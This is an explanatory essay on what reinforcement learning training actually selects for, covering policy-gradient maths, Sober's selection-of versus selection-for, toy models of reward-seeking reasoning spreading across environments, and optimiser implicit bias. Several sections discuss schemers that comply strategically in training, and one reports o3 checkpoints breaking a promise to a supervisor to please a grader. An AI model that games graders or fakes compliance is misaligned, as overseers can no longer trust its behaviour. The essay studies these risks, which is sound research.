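# When training keeps parameters for reasons other than the behaviour its reward measures

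## What it means for training to select

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training sets these by running the network on many examples, scoring its outputs, and changing the parameters slightly so that later outputs score better. Researchers often describe this as a form of selection, because some possible parameter settings persist through training and others disappear. Several settings can earn the same score, and the training procedure has tendencies of its own that affect where the parameters end up, so a good score may not fully explain why a setting persists. The selection criterion is the property that actually explains why some settings, or some parts of a network, persist and others do not. It can differ from the behaviour that the score measures, even when the score is correct.

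### Rewards and updates

A reward is a score for behaviour where higher is better, and a loss is one where lower is better. The score depends on the network's policy, which is the mapping from situations to action probabilities that its parameters produce. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next word or a whole response. An update is one change to the parameters, computed from a gradient. The gradient is a list that gives, for each parameter, the rate at which some quantity would rise if that parameter increased slightly.

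In *CSC421/2516 Lecture 20*, a set of university slides, Grosse and Ba compare two ways of training a network to recognise handwritten digits. With a loss, the update raises the probability of the correct digit, whatever the network would have guessed. With a reward, the network samples a guess from its policy and receives 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. The size of the update is proportional to the reward, so a right guess becomes more likely, but nothing changes after a wrong one. A reward of 0 also doesn't show which of the other nine digits was correct.

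The second method follows the policy-gradient rule. After the network has sampled an action a in a situation s, its parameters θ change by

Δθ = α × A × ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here α is the learning rate, a small number that scales every step, and πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action. The last factor is the gradient of the logarithm of that probability, which is the direction in parameter space that increases the action's probability fastest. A is the advantage, which is how much better the sampled action scored than a baseline, usually the average of its group. The parameters move in the gradient's direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, and the size of the advantage scales the step.

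Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced algorithms of this form under the name REINFORCE. Expected reward is the sum, over all possible actions, of each action's probability times its reward, so its gradient is the sum of each reward times the gradient of that probability. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The sum is therefore the average, over actions the policy samples, of the reward times the gradient of the action's log probability, and a single sample gives an unbiased estimate of it. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update, because probabilities add up to one and so their gradients add up to zero, but it does change single updates a lot. If the reward were 10 for a wrong digit and 11 for a right one, as in an example from Grosse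 and Ba, the rule without a baseline would make every guess more likely after the network had made it, right or wrong.

One of Williams's examples shows how much of an update depends on things other than the reward. A single unit fires (y = 1) with probability p and otherwise does not (y = 0). The weight on its input x changes by α × (r − r̄) × (y − p) × x, where r is the reward and r̄ is a running average of earlier rewards. If p is 0.8, the input is 1 and the reward exceeds the average by 1, the same reward raises the weight by 0.2α when the unit fired and lowers it by 0.8α when it did not. A weight whose input was 0 does not change, however large the reward. The reward enters only as a multiplier, and the direction of the update comes from the network's current state and what it happened to sample.

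Language models still learn in this way. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) describes group-based policy gradients as the dominant approach in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answers. The model writes several responses to one prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and the update averages advantage times gradient over the group. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses a version without the division. There, if one correct response earns 1 and three wrong ones earn 0, the correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. If all four responses are correct, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update, however much their reasoning differs. These methods also limit how much one update can change the policy. Many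 add a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and this penalty affects the parameters independently of the reward.

Williams proved that the rule's average update never points away from higher expected reward, and that with a single learning rate for all parameters it equals that rate times the gradient of expected reward. This guarantee does not determine which parameter settings training reaches when several earn the maximum expected reward. The gradient is zero at each of them, so the average update is also zero, and the reward does not move the network from one to another.

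### Why "selection" is partly a metaphor

Natural selection requires variation in a population of organisms, and at least some of that variation must be heritable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*. *Models Don't Get Reward*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, applies this idea to reinforcement learning. It compares training to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the ones that don't. After enough generations the dogs sit on command, even though none of them was ever given a treat. In the same way, the post argues, reward shapes a model's parameters, but the model never receives it as a person receives a wage.

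*Models Don't Get Reward* is right that a model doesn't receive reward the way a dog receives a biscuit, but ordinary training has only one model, not a population to breed from. Each update changes a single parameter vector and overwrites the old one. Pope notes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the best known way to use a computing budget is to train one big model rather than millions of tiny ones with slightly different designs. The responses that a language model writes to one prompt all come from the same parameters and none has offspring, so they only loosely resemble a population. Because the single vector moves in small steps, it can also reach only the parameter settings along its path. A reader's comment on *Models Don't Get Reward* points out that a setting may earn very high reward and still not draw training towards it if the settings around it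 score badly.

The selection metaphor still leaves the question of why training produced one result rather than another it could have produced. The answer depends on what we count as the result.

Training can select a whole solution, meaning one complete setting of the parameters. The alternatives are then mostly hypothetical. They are the settings that the same training would have reached from another random start, or with the examples in another order.

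It can also be a component inside the network, such as a circuit that makes a robot more likely to pick up litter when litter is in view. Components do exist side by side, and they can gain or lose influence relative to one another. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what drives the choices of trained systems, suggests measuring a component's influence by disabling it, for instance by setting some weights to zero, and computing the KL divergence between the network's action probabilities with and without it. If the divergence is larger after further training, the component has gained influence. The essay offers this measure only as an illustration, because the weights that are easy to switch off may not correspond to anything meaningful.

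Finally, developers save copies of a model during training, test them, and decide which to release. Here "select" is nearly literal, because people discard some of several candidates. They may go by evaluation results that played no part in the reward, or by their impressions from using the model, so the copy they release may not be the one with the highest training reward. When developers reject a copy, they also discard the components in it, including any that gained influence throughout training.

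### Selection of an object and selection for a property

Something that survives a sorting process keeps all its properties, most of which may have had nothing to do with its survival. In his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*, the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* from selection *for*, and explained the difference with a child's toy. *From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) describes the toy as a stack of four platforms with holes that get narrower from top to bottom, and with balls of several sizes and colours inside. When the toy is shaken, only the smallest balls, which are also the green ones, reach the bottom. There was selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because the holes sort by width and a small red ball would also have fallen through.

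*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) distinguishes selection for a trait from selection of a trait. Selection for a trait means that having the trait *causes* organisms to survive and reproduce better. Selection of a trait means only that organisms with it have higher average fitness than organisms without it. Biologists know of several ways there can be selection of a trait without selection for it. For example, one gene may have two effects, only one of which is useful, or a neutral gene may spread because it sits close to an advantageous one on the same chromosome.

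Not everyone accepts that the distinction holds when two traits always occur together. Hearts, for example, always both pump blood and make thumping noises. Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued in *What Darwin Got Wrong* that natural selection cannot then have been for one trait and not the other. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that selection-for is an ordinary causal relation that experiments can detect. An experimenter could stop some hearts from pumping but let them thump, muffle the thump of others but let them pump, and see which animals do worse. Geneticists do much the same when they knock out one of two correlated genes, then the other, then both.

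Sober seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange, and the point matters for neural networks, where perfect correlations are common. A rewarded behaviour may coincide with some other property of the network on every training example, and then we can't tell from the rewards alone which of the two made the difference. We can find out by intervening, either by disabling a component or by changing the training so that the two properties no longer occur together. In Sober's terms, the selection criterion is whatever there was selection *for*.

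Luque objects instead that the toy sieve makes selection look like a filter. He proposes a game in which each blue ball makes two copies of itself per generation and each red ball makes one. By the seventh generation there are 547 blue balls and 53 red ones. There has been selection for being blue, even though no ball has been removed. This game describes the components of a network better than the sieve does, because an update makes some components count for more in the output and others for less, and need not delete any.

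### Three departures, and what sets them apart from a bad reward

The criterion can depart from the rewarded behaviour by breaking a tie. Two parameter settings earn the same reward in training, and training reaches one rather than the other because of some other property. This matters if the two behave differently outside training, as they may. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on behavioural selection, stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can come from different motives and lead to very different behaviour once a system is in use.

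A stronger departure occurs when something outweighs a difference in reward, so that training ends at one setting even though a better-scoring one exists. The essay on behavioural selection gives an example: many current models probably finish training without learning certain tricks that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them. Of the three departures, only this one must produce regret, which is the best achievable expected reward minus the expected reward of the current policy; a tie can be settled either way with zero regret.

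In the remaining case, training carries along a trait that the reward never measured, as the sieve collects green. The policy-gradient rule creates many opportunities for this. Grosse and Ba observe that when a run of actions turns out well, the rule reinforces every action in the run, even the bad ones. Many of these accidents cancel out over many samples, but they may not when the same parameters produce both the rewarded behaviour and the extra trait, because an update that strengthens the behaviour also changes the trait.

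All of this can happen even when the reward is correct. A misspecified reward, which gives the wrong behaviour a higher score, is a separate and better-known problem. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* discusses how a learned stand-in for the true reward can lead to unwanted behaviour, for instance by overlooking side effects.

Suppose an office hires typists with a test. If the test counts keystrokes per minute, the winner may be someone who leans on the space bar. The office then has a misspecified reward, which it could fix by changing what the test counts. Suppose instead that the test counts correct words per minute, which is a fair measure of good typing. This test ranks good typing above bad, but it doesn't fully explain who gets hired. If two applicants get the same score, the manager might break the tie by taking the one whose name comes first in the alphabet. If the manager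 passes over the fastest applicant because another lives closer to the office, distance has outweighed a difference in score. And if the fastest applicants all learned at one college that also taught them to put two spaces after a full stop, the office will fill up with people who type two spaces, even though nobody tested for it.

The border between the two cases is not perfectly sharp. Someone who dislikes double spaces could say that the test should have counted them, and a reward that overlooks side effects is misspecified in this sense. The cases differ in whether the score ever ranks the wrong behaviour above the right one on the task it was meant to measure. Keystrokes per minute sometimes does this, unlike correct words per minute.

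### Four views of the criterion

Researchers disagree about what training in fact selects for, and their answers fall into four broad views:

- Rewarded behaviour decides what survives, so the components that persist are those whose actions in training bring about their own reinforcement.
- The optimiser's inductive bias, its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training signal equally well, determines which of the equally rewarded solutions training arrives at.
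- Reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, so the reasoning that was at work when a rewarded answer appeared persists, even if other reasoning would have earned as much.
- Parts of a network compete for their own survival, so a component can persist because it keeps its influence over the rest of the network and not because it helps the whole to earn reward.

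## The view that rewarded behaviour decides what survives

A reward depends only on what a network does. On this view, training strengthens high-scoring actions and the computations that produce them, so we can predict which computations persist from the behaviour each one causes.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris base a prediction method on this idea in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They define a cognitive pattern as any computation inside a model that influences its actions. A pattern is fit if the actions it causes lead it to gain influence. To estimate a pattern's fitness, we work out what it would make the model do in training and then trace how those actions affect the update.

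Suppose a coding model earns reward for passing tests, and one of its learned patterns makes it favour whatever raises the reward figure in the log files. No update depends on the log, which only records the reward. But if passing tests is the best way to raise the logged figure, the pattern will lead the model to pass tests, and training will reinforce the pattern. Raising the figure without passing more tests would not reinforce it. A pattern can therefore spread by making the model pursue something that only correlates with reinforcement, provided this leads to rewarded actions.

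The main argument for the view is that capable systems are good at causing outcomes through their actions, so we should expect the patterns in them to be those whose actions cause their own reinforcement. This argument doesn't require a theory of how networks represent goals, and it applies to any process that responds to behaviour, including developers' choices about which copy of a model to release.

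Mallen and Shlegeris also argue that training favours general patterns over narrow habits. A narrow habit doesn't help on a new kind of task, whereas a pattern of reasoning about what would score well helps immediately, so the update strengthens it. They compare this with how language models learn from text. Each passage trains a model both to reproduce that passage and to apply general rules that would have predicted it, and the general rules end up stronger because many passages reinforce them. The argument is weaker if training is not very varied, because if developers use only a handful of reward functions, one narrow motive for each may be enough to earn full reward.

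In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence that reward selects patterns by their behaviour. They first trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, on transcripts from two invented characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions correctly if they are labelled A and refuses if they are labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. After this stage the model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. The reward did not depend on the names, but the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, even though the underlying questions were identical.

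Training on B questions selected Bob in the same way. The result also held in larger models, and in a version where one character reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. The conditions favoured the view, because the researchers had installed both patterns beforehand in equal amounts. The experiment shows that reward can select between existing patterns by what they do, but it doesn't show which patterns arise in ordinary training. Selecting Alice also selected her refusal to answer B questions, which the reward never measured.

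### Three kinds of motive, one behaviour

In a 2026 follow-up to the essay, Mallen describes three kinds of motive that would all produce the most strongly reinforced behaviour in training. By "motive" he means a pattern that favours actions expected to lead to some outcome. Attributing a motive to a model is a way of predicting what it does, and doesn't imply that the network contains anything like a human desire.

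- **Fitness-seekers** aim at their own influence on the model's later behaviour, or at something that closely causes it, such as reward. The familiar reward-seeker, which Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes as wanting high reward on the current episode, is one case.
- **Schemers** have some further goal that influence would help them reach, so they might comply in training for strategic reasons.
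- **Kludges** are collections of narrower motives, such as a liking for code that passes its tests, which together happen to add up to high-reward behaviour on the training tasks.

Mallen argues that, outside training, a competent reward-seeker that became more capable could pursue new ways to get a high score as they appeared. A kludge tuned to the training tasks would be unlikely to pursue strategies with no precedent in those tasks.

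Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* gives a small mathematical version of the same problem. In its simulation, an aligned and a misaligned pattern succeed equally often in training but behave differently elsewhere. Runs that start with different proportions of the two have identical training curves, but only the runs that start with more of the aligned pattern behave well outside training.

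Fitness therefore narrows the list of likely survivors but does not determine which of them survive. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian inference, in which a conclusion depends on both the evidence and the prior probabilities. Fitness corresponds to the evidence, and the prior covers everything else that makes a pattern more or less likely, such as how common it was before reinforcement learning began or how many parameters it takes to represent. This is a large concession, because if the view needs a strong prior to explain the outcome, it no longer explains it by behaviour alone.

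Mallen also concedes that his account leaves out reflection, meaning a model's own deliberation about what to aim for, which he thinks might be the main cause of AI motives. The account omits culture too. Selection among our ancestors helps explain why many people want children or status, but much human motivation comes from cultural evolution. Mallen expects culture to shape AI motives in a similar way once AI systems stay coherent over long periods and can pass memories between copies. Both omissions seem to matter most for predicting how motives develop after release. They matter less for the narrower claim that behaviour determines which patterns survive training, though a model that reasons at length during training could reflect then too.

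### A toy model of reasoning about reward

A model could in principle memorise a good action for every training task and earn full reward without representing reward at all. But researchers have seen models reason about their graders without being prompted. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, uses a toy model to work out when such reasoning should spread.

The toy model sorts every response into one of two types. In some responses the network reasons about how to obtain reward and acts accordingly. In the others it relies on habits that suit the particular task. For a single environment, meaning one kind of training task, let p be the chance that a response reasons about reward. Let S be the success rate of the responses that do, and L the success rate of those that don't. Expected reward is then

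J = p·S + (1 − p)·L

The difference S − L is the skill gap. It is positive if reasoning about reward helps.

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, so the toy model describes each by its logit, the logarithm of its odds. The logit of p, for example, is log(p / (1 − p)). If this logit rises by a small amount, p rises by p(1 − p) times that amount. Moving each logit along the gradient of J then gives

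rate of change of logit(p) = αp · p(1 − p) · (S − L)

rate of change of logit(S) = αS · p · S(1 − S)

rate of change of logit(L) = αL · (1 − p) · L(1 − L)

The constants αp, αS and αL are learnabilities, which set how quickly each quantity responds to training. The equation for p resembles the replicator dynamics that biologists use to describe competing types in a population, but here the success rates also change.

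We can also read the equation for p as a policy-gradient update. Responses that reason about reward have an average score of S, and the average over all responses is J, so their advantage is S − J, which equals (1 − p)(S − L). Multiplying this by p, the probability that the network samples such a response, gives the rate in the equation. Geodesic's post and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both derive the same product of probability and advantage for a choice among several actions. A rare pattern gains slowly even when its advantage is large, because the network seldom samples it.

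The other two equations describe how the network improves with practice. It gets better at reasoning about reward only on the fraction p of responses where it uses that reasoning, and it improves its local skill on all the others.

### A better pattern that fails to spread

Suppose that all three learnabilities equal 1 and that the network starts with p = 0.01, S = 0.6 and L = 0.4. Reasoning about reward is rare, but it succeeds 1.5 times as often as the alternative. If rewarded behaviour decides what survives, this pattern looks like it should take over.

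The logit of p initially changes at a rate of 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.00198. The logit of L changes at 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 0.238, which is 120 times faster. The logit of S changes at only 0.0024, because the network gets so little practice at reasoning about reward. Solving the equations shows that L catches up with S after about 3.4 units of time, when p has risen from 1% to about 1.003%. After that, L exceeds S, so the rate for p turns negative and reasoning about reward slowly becomes rarer.

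If the success rates were fixed, with S at 0.6 and L at 0.4, p would instead approach 1, although it would take about 540 units of time to reach one half. Barzdukas and colleagues prove more generally that if a policy is a weighted mixture of fixed patterns, and training adjusts only the weights, then continuous gradient ascent drives the weight of every pattern with less than the highest reward to zero. In the worked case, the local skill improves long before this process has any effect.

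L continues to rise towards 1, so no reward is lost in the end. Reasoning about reward could also have reached full success with enough practice, so both patterns can eventually earn the same reward. The local habits prevail because they began with 99% of the practice. Reasoning about reward earned more at the start, so ranking the patterns by their current reward would have given the wrong prediction.

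*Physics of RL* identifies two ways for reasoning about reward (S) to win against local habits (L) in a single environment. S may start out more skilled, with a lead that L is slow to close, or it may start level with L and improve fast enough to pull ahead. At p = 0.01, S gets one ninety-ninth as much practice as L, so if they start level, S pulls ahead only if its learnability is more than 99 times L's.

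A commenter under *Physics of RL* points out that the original account of behavioural selection left out learnability. The commenter would previously have said that training selects the reward-seeking patterns that use the most effective strategies, but now thinks it is probably better to separate a motive from how quickly its skill improves. It isn't clear to the commenter which motives this favours. Thinking about reward might help a model find good strategies and carry them from one task to another. Habits tied to a particular task might instead make the best strategies for that task easier to notice and learn.

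### How more environments can reverse the result

Training usually covers many environments, and learning in one can affect behaviour in another. *Physics of RL* calls this transfer. Suppose there are N identical environments and that a fraction c of each update in one carries over to every other. If these effects simply add up, each environment behaves as if its learnability were

α × (1 + (N − 1)·c)

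The fraction c can differ for p, S and L. If it were the same for all three, adding environments would speed everything up equally and the same pattern would win, only sooner. Diversity helps reasoning about reward if that reasoning transfers better than local habits do, which is plausible for at least some tasks. Checking what a grader rewards may be useful in both a coding task and a legal one, while a trick for a particular programming library is useful only in the coding task.

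In an extreme version of the worked case, updates to p and S transfer completely (c = 1) and updates to L don't transfer at all (c = 0). With 100 environments, the initial rates change as follows.

| Quantity | Starting value | Rate of its logit, 1 environment | Rate of its logit, 100 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance of reasoning about reward | 0.01 | 0.00198 | 0.198 |
| S, success rate with such reasoning | 0.6 | 0.0024 | 0.24 |
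| L, success rate without it | 0.4 | 0.238 | 0.238 |

Now S improves about as fast as L, so the gap stays open and p keeps rising. As p rises, the network gets more practice at reasoning about reward, which raises S further. The chance of reasoning about reward passes one half after roughly five units of time and continues towards 1, even though the reward in each environment is unchanged.

The critical diversity is the smallest number of environments at which reasoning about reward dominates after training. *Physics of RL* plots it against the initial value of p and finds a nearly straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so each tenfold drop in initial p multiplies the number of environments needed by roughly the same factor. The complete-transfer case suggests why. While p is small, the rates for reasoning about reward depend on p and the number of environments only through their product,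 so a pattern that starts ten times rarer needs about ten times as many environments to follow the same course.

Real environments differ, so the post also simulates varied ones. Each environment is a point in an abstract space, transfer depends on how close two points are, and the starting values and learnabilities are random. The simulations cover up to 10,000 environments and three ways of arranging them. Reasoning about reward again becomes more common as diversity increases, provided it gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills. The slopes are informative, but the absolute values of critical diversity mean little because the post rescales the distances between environments to keep the numbers manageable.

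### Assumptions and tests

*Physics of RL* acknowledges that several of the toy model's assumptions are unrealistic. In the model, every response either reasons about reward or doesn't, and a single number measures how inclined the network is to do so. Both skills can reach perfect success, and transfer effects add linearly. The network also trains on all environments at once, although the post reports that training on increasingly hard tasks in sequence seems to give qualitatively similar results.

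The most doubtful assumption is that the two skills develop separately, so that getting better at a task through habit does not improve responses that reason about reward. A model that has learned to write working code can presumably still write it after thinking about the grader. The post suggests a variant in which local learning also raises S but not the reverse, and predicts that reasoning about reward would win more easily there. In the worked case, the rapid growth of L would then close the gap more slowly, giving p longer to rise.

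Other omissions could favour either side. One reader argues that the model should account for how hard skills are to acquire. If one widely useful skill can replace hundreds of local ones, training should favour it because the network can reach the same performance with less learning. But if reasoning about reward works only on top of local skills that the network must learn anyway, it requires extra learning for little benefit. Developers may also penalise long reasoning, so thinking about the grader could lower the reward.

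Evidence from a large model fits the prediction that reasoning about reward can spread. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints (copies saved during training) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model acts differently when its beliefs about the grader change. To measure this, they trained two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set reversed the two preferences.

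The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. At a late checkpoint, the copy trained to believe that the grader rewards task completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy trained to believe the opposite. At an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations that used harmless style preferences, such as double quotes, the model's tendency to side with the grader over users or developers generally increased during training. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the results stayed comparatively flat. This counts against the simpler explanation that later checkpoints just learn better from documents.

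Højmark and colleagues expect the trend to continue, because following the grader is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. Their reasoning is close to the argument from transfer, but their experiment doesn't test that argument. They followed one training run and did not vary the number of environments or measure p, S and L separately. The strength of the trend also differed between evaluations.

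*Physics of RL* argues that existing training runs are too complicated for such a test and proposes small, purpose-built models instead. Researchers would choose environments where reasoning about reward helps, and use supervised training to make that reasoning common enough for reinforcement learning to find. They would first train on each environment alone, to see whether larger skill gaps lead to faster spread and whether reasoning about reward transfers better than local habits, and then train on groups of environments. If the theoretical model is right, reasoning about reward should need less initial supervised training as the groups get larger.

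## The view that the optimiser chooses among equally rewarded solutions

Mallen and Shlegeris leave the choice among equally rewarded solutions to a prior, and research on optimisers describes part of that prior. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. The solution it reaches, among several equally good ones, can depend on the parameters' starting values, the step size, the noise in the gradients, and whether weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at each update. Most of this research uses losses and fairly small image classifiers, so applying it to language models that learn from rewards is largely an extrapolation.

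### Step size and stability

Take a model with two parameters, a and b, and the loss

L = (ab − 1)²

The loss is zero wherever ab = 1, so (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (3, 1/3) are all perfect solutions. Together the perfect solutions form the floor of a curved valley, and the walls of the valley are steeper in some places than in others. At any point on the floor, the second derivatives of the loss form a matrix, the Hessian, whose largest eigenvalue is

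S = 2(a² + b²)

This is the curvature in the steepest direction. Researchers call it the sharpness of the solution, and call a solution with low sharpness flat.

Suppose the parameters lie a small distance x from the floor in the steepest direction. The gradient there is about S·x, so a step with learning rate h changes the distance from x to (1 − hS)·x. The distance shrinks only if hS is below 2. With a learning rate of 0.2, S must be below 10, so a² + b² must be below 5. At (2, 0.5) the sum is 4.25 and each step multiplies the distance by −0.7, so the parameters settle on the floor. At (3, 1/3) the sum is 9.11 and the factor is −2.64, so they jump from one wall of the valley to the other, further each time.

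When gradient descent starts at (3, 0.34), where the loss is only 0.0004, the loss climbs to about 15 within six steps. By the tenth step the parameters have settled near (−0.84, −1.19), where a² + b² is about 2.1 and the product is again 1. With a step size of 0.1, the limit on a² + b² would be 10, and gradient descent could have stayed near (3, 1/3). The two solutions have equal loss, and only the step size rules out the one at (3, 1/3).

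### Starting values and behaviour on new inputs

In that example every perfect solution computes the same function, so it makes no practical difference which one survives. A slightly larger network shows how the choice can affect behaviour. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and three parameters, and its output is

w·x1 + u·v·x2

The only training example has x1 = x2 = 1 and a target of 1, so the network fits it perfectly whenever w + uv = 1.

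Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under gradient flow each parameter changes in proportion to its effect on the output, which is 1 for w, v for u, and u for v. If u and v start out equal they remain equal, so u changes at u times the rate of w. With w starting at 0 and u at u0, this gives

u = u0·e^w

Training stops when w + u² = 1, that is, when w + u0²·e^(2w) = 1. Solving this for two starting values gives different networks.

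| Starting value of u and v | Final w | Final uv | Sharpness | w² + u² + v² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.935 | 0.065 | 2.3 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 5.1 | 1.60 |

Both networks fit the training example perfectly. On an input with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, which training never included, the first outputs 0.065 and the second 0.77. The product path learns slowly when u and v are small, because each scales the other's gradient, so w supplies most of the required output before the product path contributes much.

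Step size can also change the behaviour here. The sharpness of a perfect solution is 2(1 + u² + v²), so with a step size of 0.5 only solutions with u² + v² below 1 are stable. Since 2uv never exceeds u² + v², every stable solution gives an output below 0.5 on the new input, so the network that started from 0.7 could not have reached its solution with this step size.

Training favours x1 because of how the network is built, not because of what x1 represents. If x1 had the product path and x2 the single weight, the same training would favour x2. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier result that fits this example, for larger models of the same kind called diagonal linear networks, a simple architecture often used in theory. With very small starting values, gradient flow behaves as if it penalised the sum of the absolute weights, which favours solutions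 that use few inputs.

### The penalty hidden in a finite step

Step size affects the outcome even when training is stable. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculated this effect by comparing one step of gradient descent with gradient flow over the same time. The step moves the parameters by −h∇E, where E is the loss and ∇E its gradient. Gradient flow moves them by about −h∇E + (h²/2)H∇E, where H is the Hessian, because the gradient changes along the way. The step therefore differs from the flow by −(h²/2)H∇E. Since H∇E is half the gradient of ‖∇E‖², the squared length of the gradient, gradient descent closely follows gradient flow on a modified loss:

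Ẽ = E + (h/4)‖∇E‖²

The extra term penalises steep regions, and a larger step makes the penalty stronger. Barrett and Dherin call this implicit gradient regularisation. A regulariser is a term that favours some solutions over others that fit equally well, and this one is implicit because nobody added it to the loss.

For the loss (ab − 1)², the modified loss is (ab − 1)²·[1 + h(a² + b²)]. It is zero at exactly the same points as the original, so the penalty never favours one perfect solution over another, but it does change the path training takes. Under gradient flow a² − b² stays constant, so the starting point determines which solution is reached. Each finite step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − 4h²(ab − 1)², which brings a and b closer together in size. Among the zero-loss solutions, a² + b² is smallest where a and b are equal. From (2, 0), gradient flow ends where a² + b² is 4.47, while gradient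 descent with step size h = 0.1 ends at about 4.32. The effect is small and stops once the loss reaches zero.

Barrett and Dherin predicted that this penalty would lead networks towards flatter solutions with better accuracy on new data, and found this in classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. Because a larger learning rate changes many things at once, they also added the penalty to the loss explicitly as a control, and this raised test accuracy too. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extended the calculation to gradients from random batches of examples, and *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extended it to the widely used optimiser Adam.

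The formula holds only for sufficiently small steps. Barrett and Dherin thought this range overlapped substantially with the learning rates people use, but later experiments on full-batch training, where each gradient uses all the examples, are evidence against this. *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* (2023) found that, on a small network, the modified loss predicted a fall in the training loss at points where it rose. The small-step result has held up well enough that *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses it as a known answer for testing a more general method of measuring such penalties.

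### The edge of stability

The formula breaks down because ordinary training does not stay in the stable region. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked sharpness during full-batch training of many networks. Sharpness tended to rise while it was below 2/h. In one image classifier under gradient flow, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Under gradient descent, when sharpness reached 2/h, the parameters began to swing from side to side, as they did near (3, 1/3), but training didn't collapse. Sharpness hovered at or just above 2/h while the loss fluctuated in the short run and fell in the long run.

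The researchers cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training to check that it was holding the sharpness down. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit of 300. Step sizes small enough to avoid the limit altogether made training unreasonably slow on a standard image dataset.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain how the swings limit the sharpness. Suppose the parameters alternate between two points at a distance x on either side of a central path, along the steepest direction. One part of the gradient pushes the parameters back towards the path, and it cancels over two steps. Another part equals ½x²∇S, where ∇S points in the direction in which sharpness increases fastest. This part has the same sign on both sides, so it doesn't cancel. On average, the swings therefore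 move the parameters towards lower sharpness, and larger swings have a stronger effect.

The central flow is the smooth path that remains after averaging out the swings. When one direction is unstable, the parameters θ follow

rate of change of θ = −h·[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

where σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Its value follows from a balance: σ² has to be just large enough for the second term to cancel the rise in sharpness that the first would cause. Cohen and colleagues ran real networks alongside this equation and found that the two stayed close over long stretches of training, while gradient flow drifted away. The modified loss of Barrett and Dherin improved slightly on gradient flow in the stable phase and failed at the edge of stability, where most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arises.

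The central flow gives a more accurate account of what the optimiser favours. Training reduces the loss as far as it can without raising sharpness above the limit set by the step size. RMSProp, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, also moves towards regions of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps. However, the derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training. The 2024 paper describes extending it to random batches as an open problem. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) cites separate studies of the edge of stability for random batches, momentum and Adam.

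### Noise that removes parts of a network

Training usually computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise. This noise can push parameters more in some directions than others because its size depends on their current values. Suppose each step multiplies a parameter by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, so its random changes are proportional to its current value. The average over many such parameters stays constant. But a typical parameter goes up about as often as it goes down, and one step of each kind leaves it at 0.75 of its former value, so it shrinks towards zero.

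Chen and colleagues show that noise can make training settle where the loss is higher, not just choose among solutions with equal loss. In their simplest case, a parameter θ has the loss ¼(θ² − μ)², which is lowest at θ = ±√μ and has a local peak at θ = 0. The noise has strength ζθ. Near zero, the loss pushes θ outwards at a rate of μ, while the noise pulls it inwards at a rate of ζ²/2. If ζ² exceeds 2μ, θ collapses to zero and stays there, despite the higher loss.

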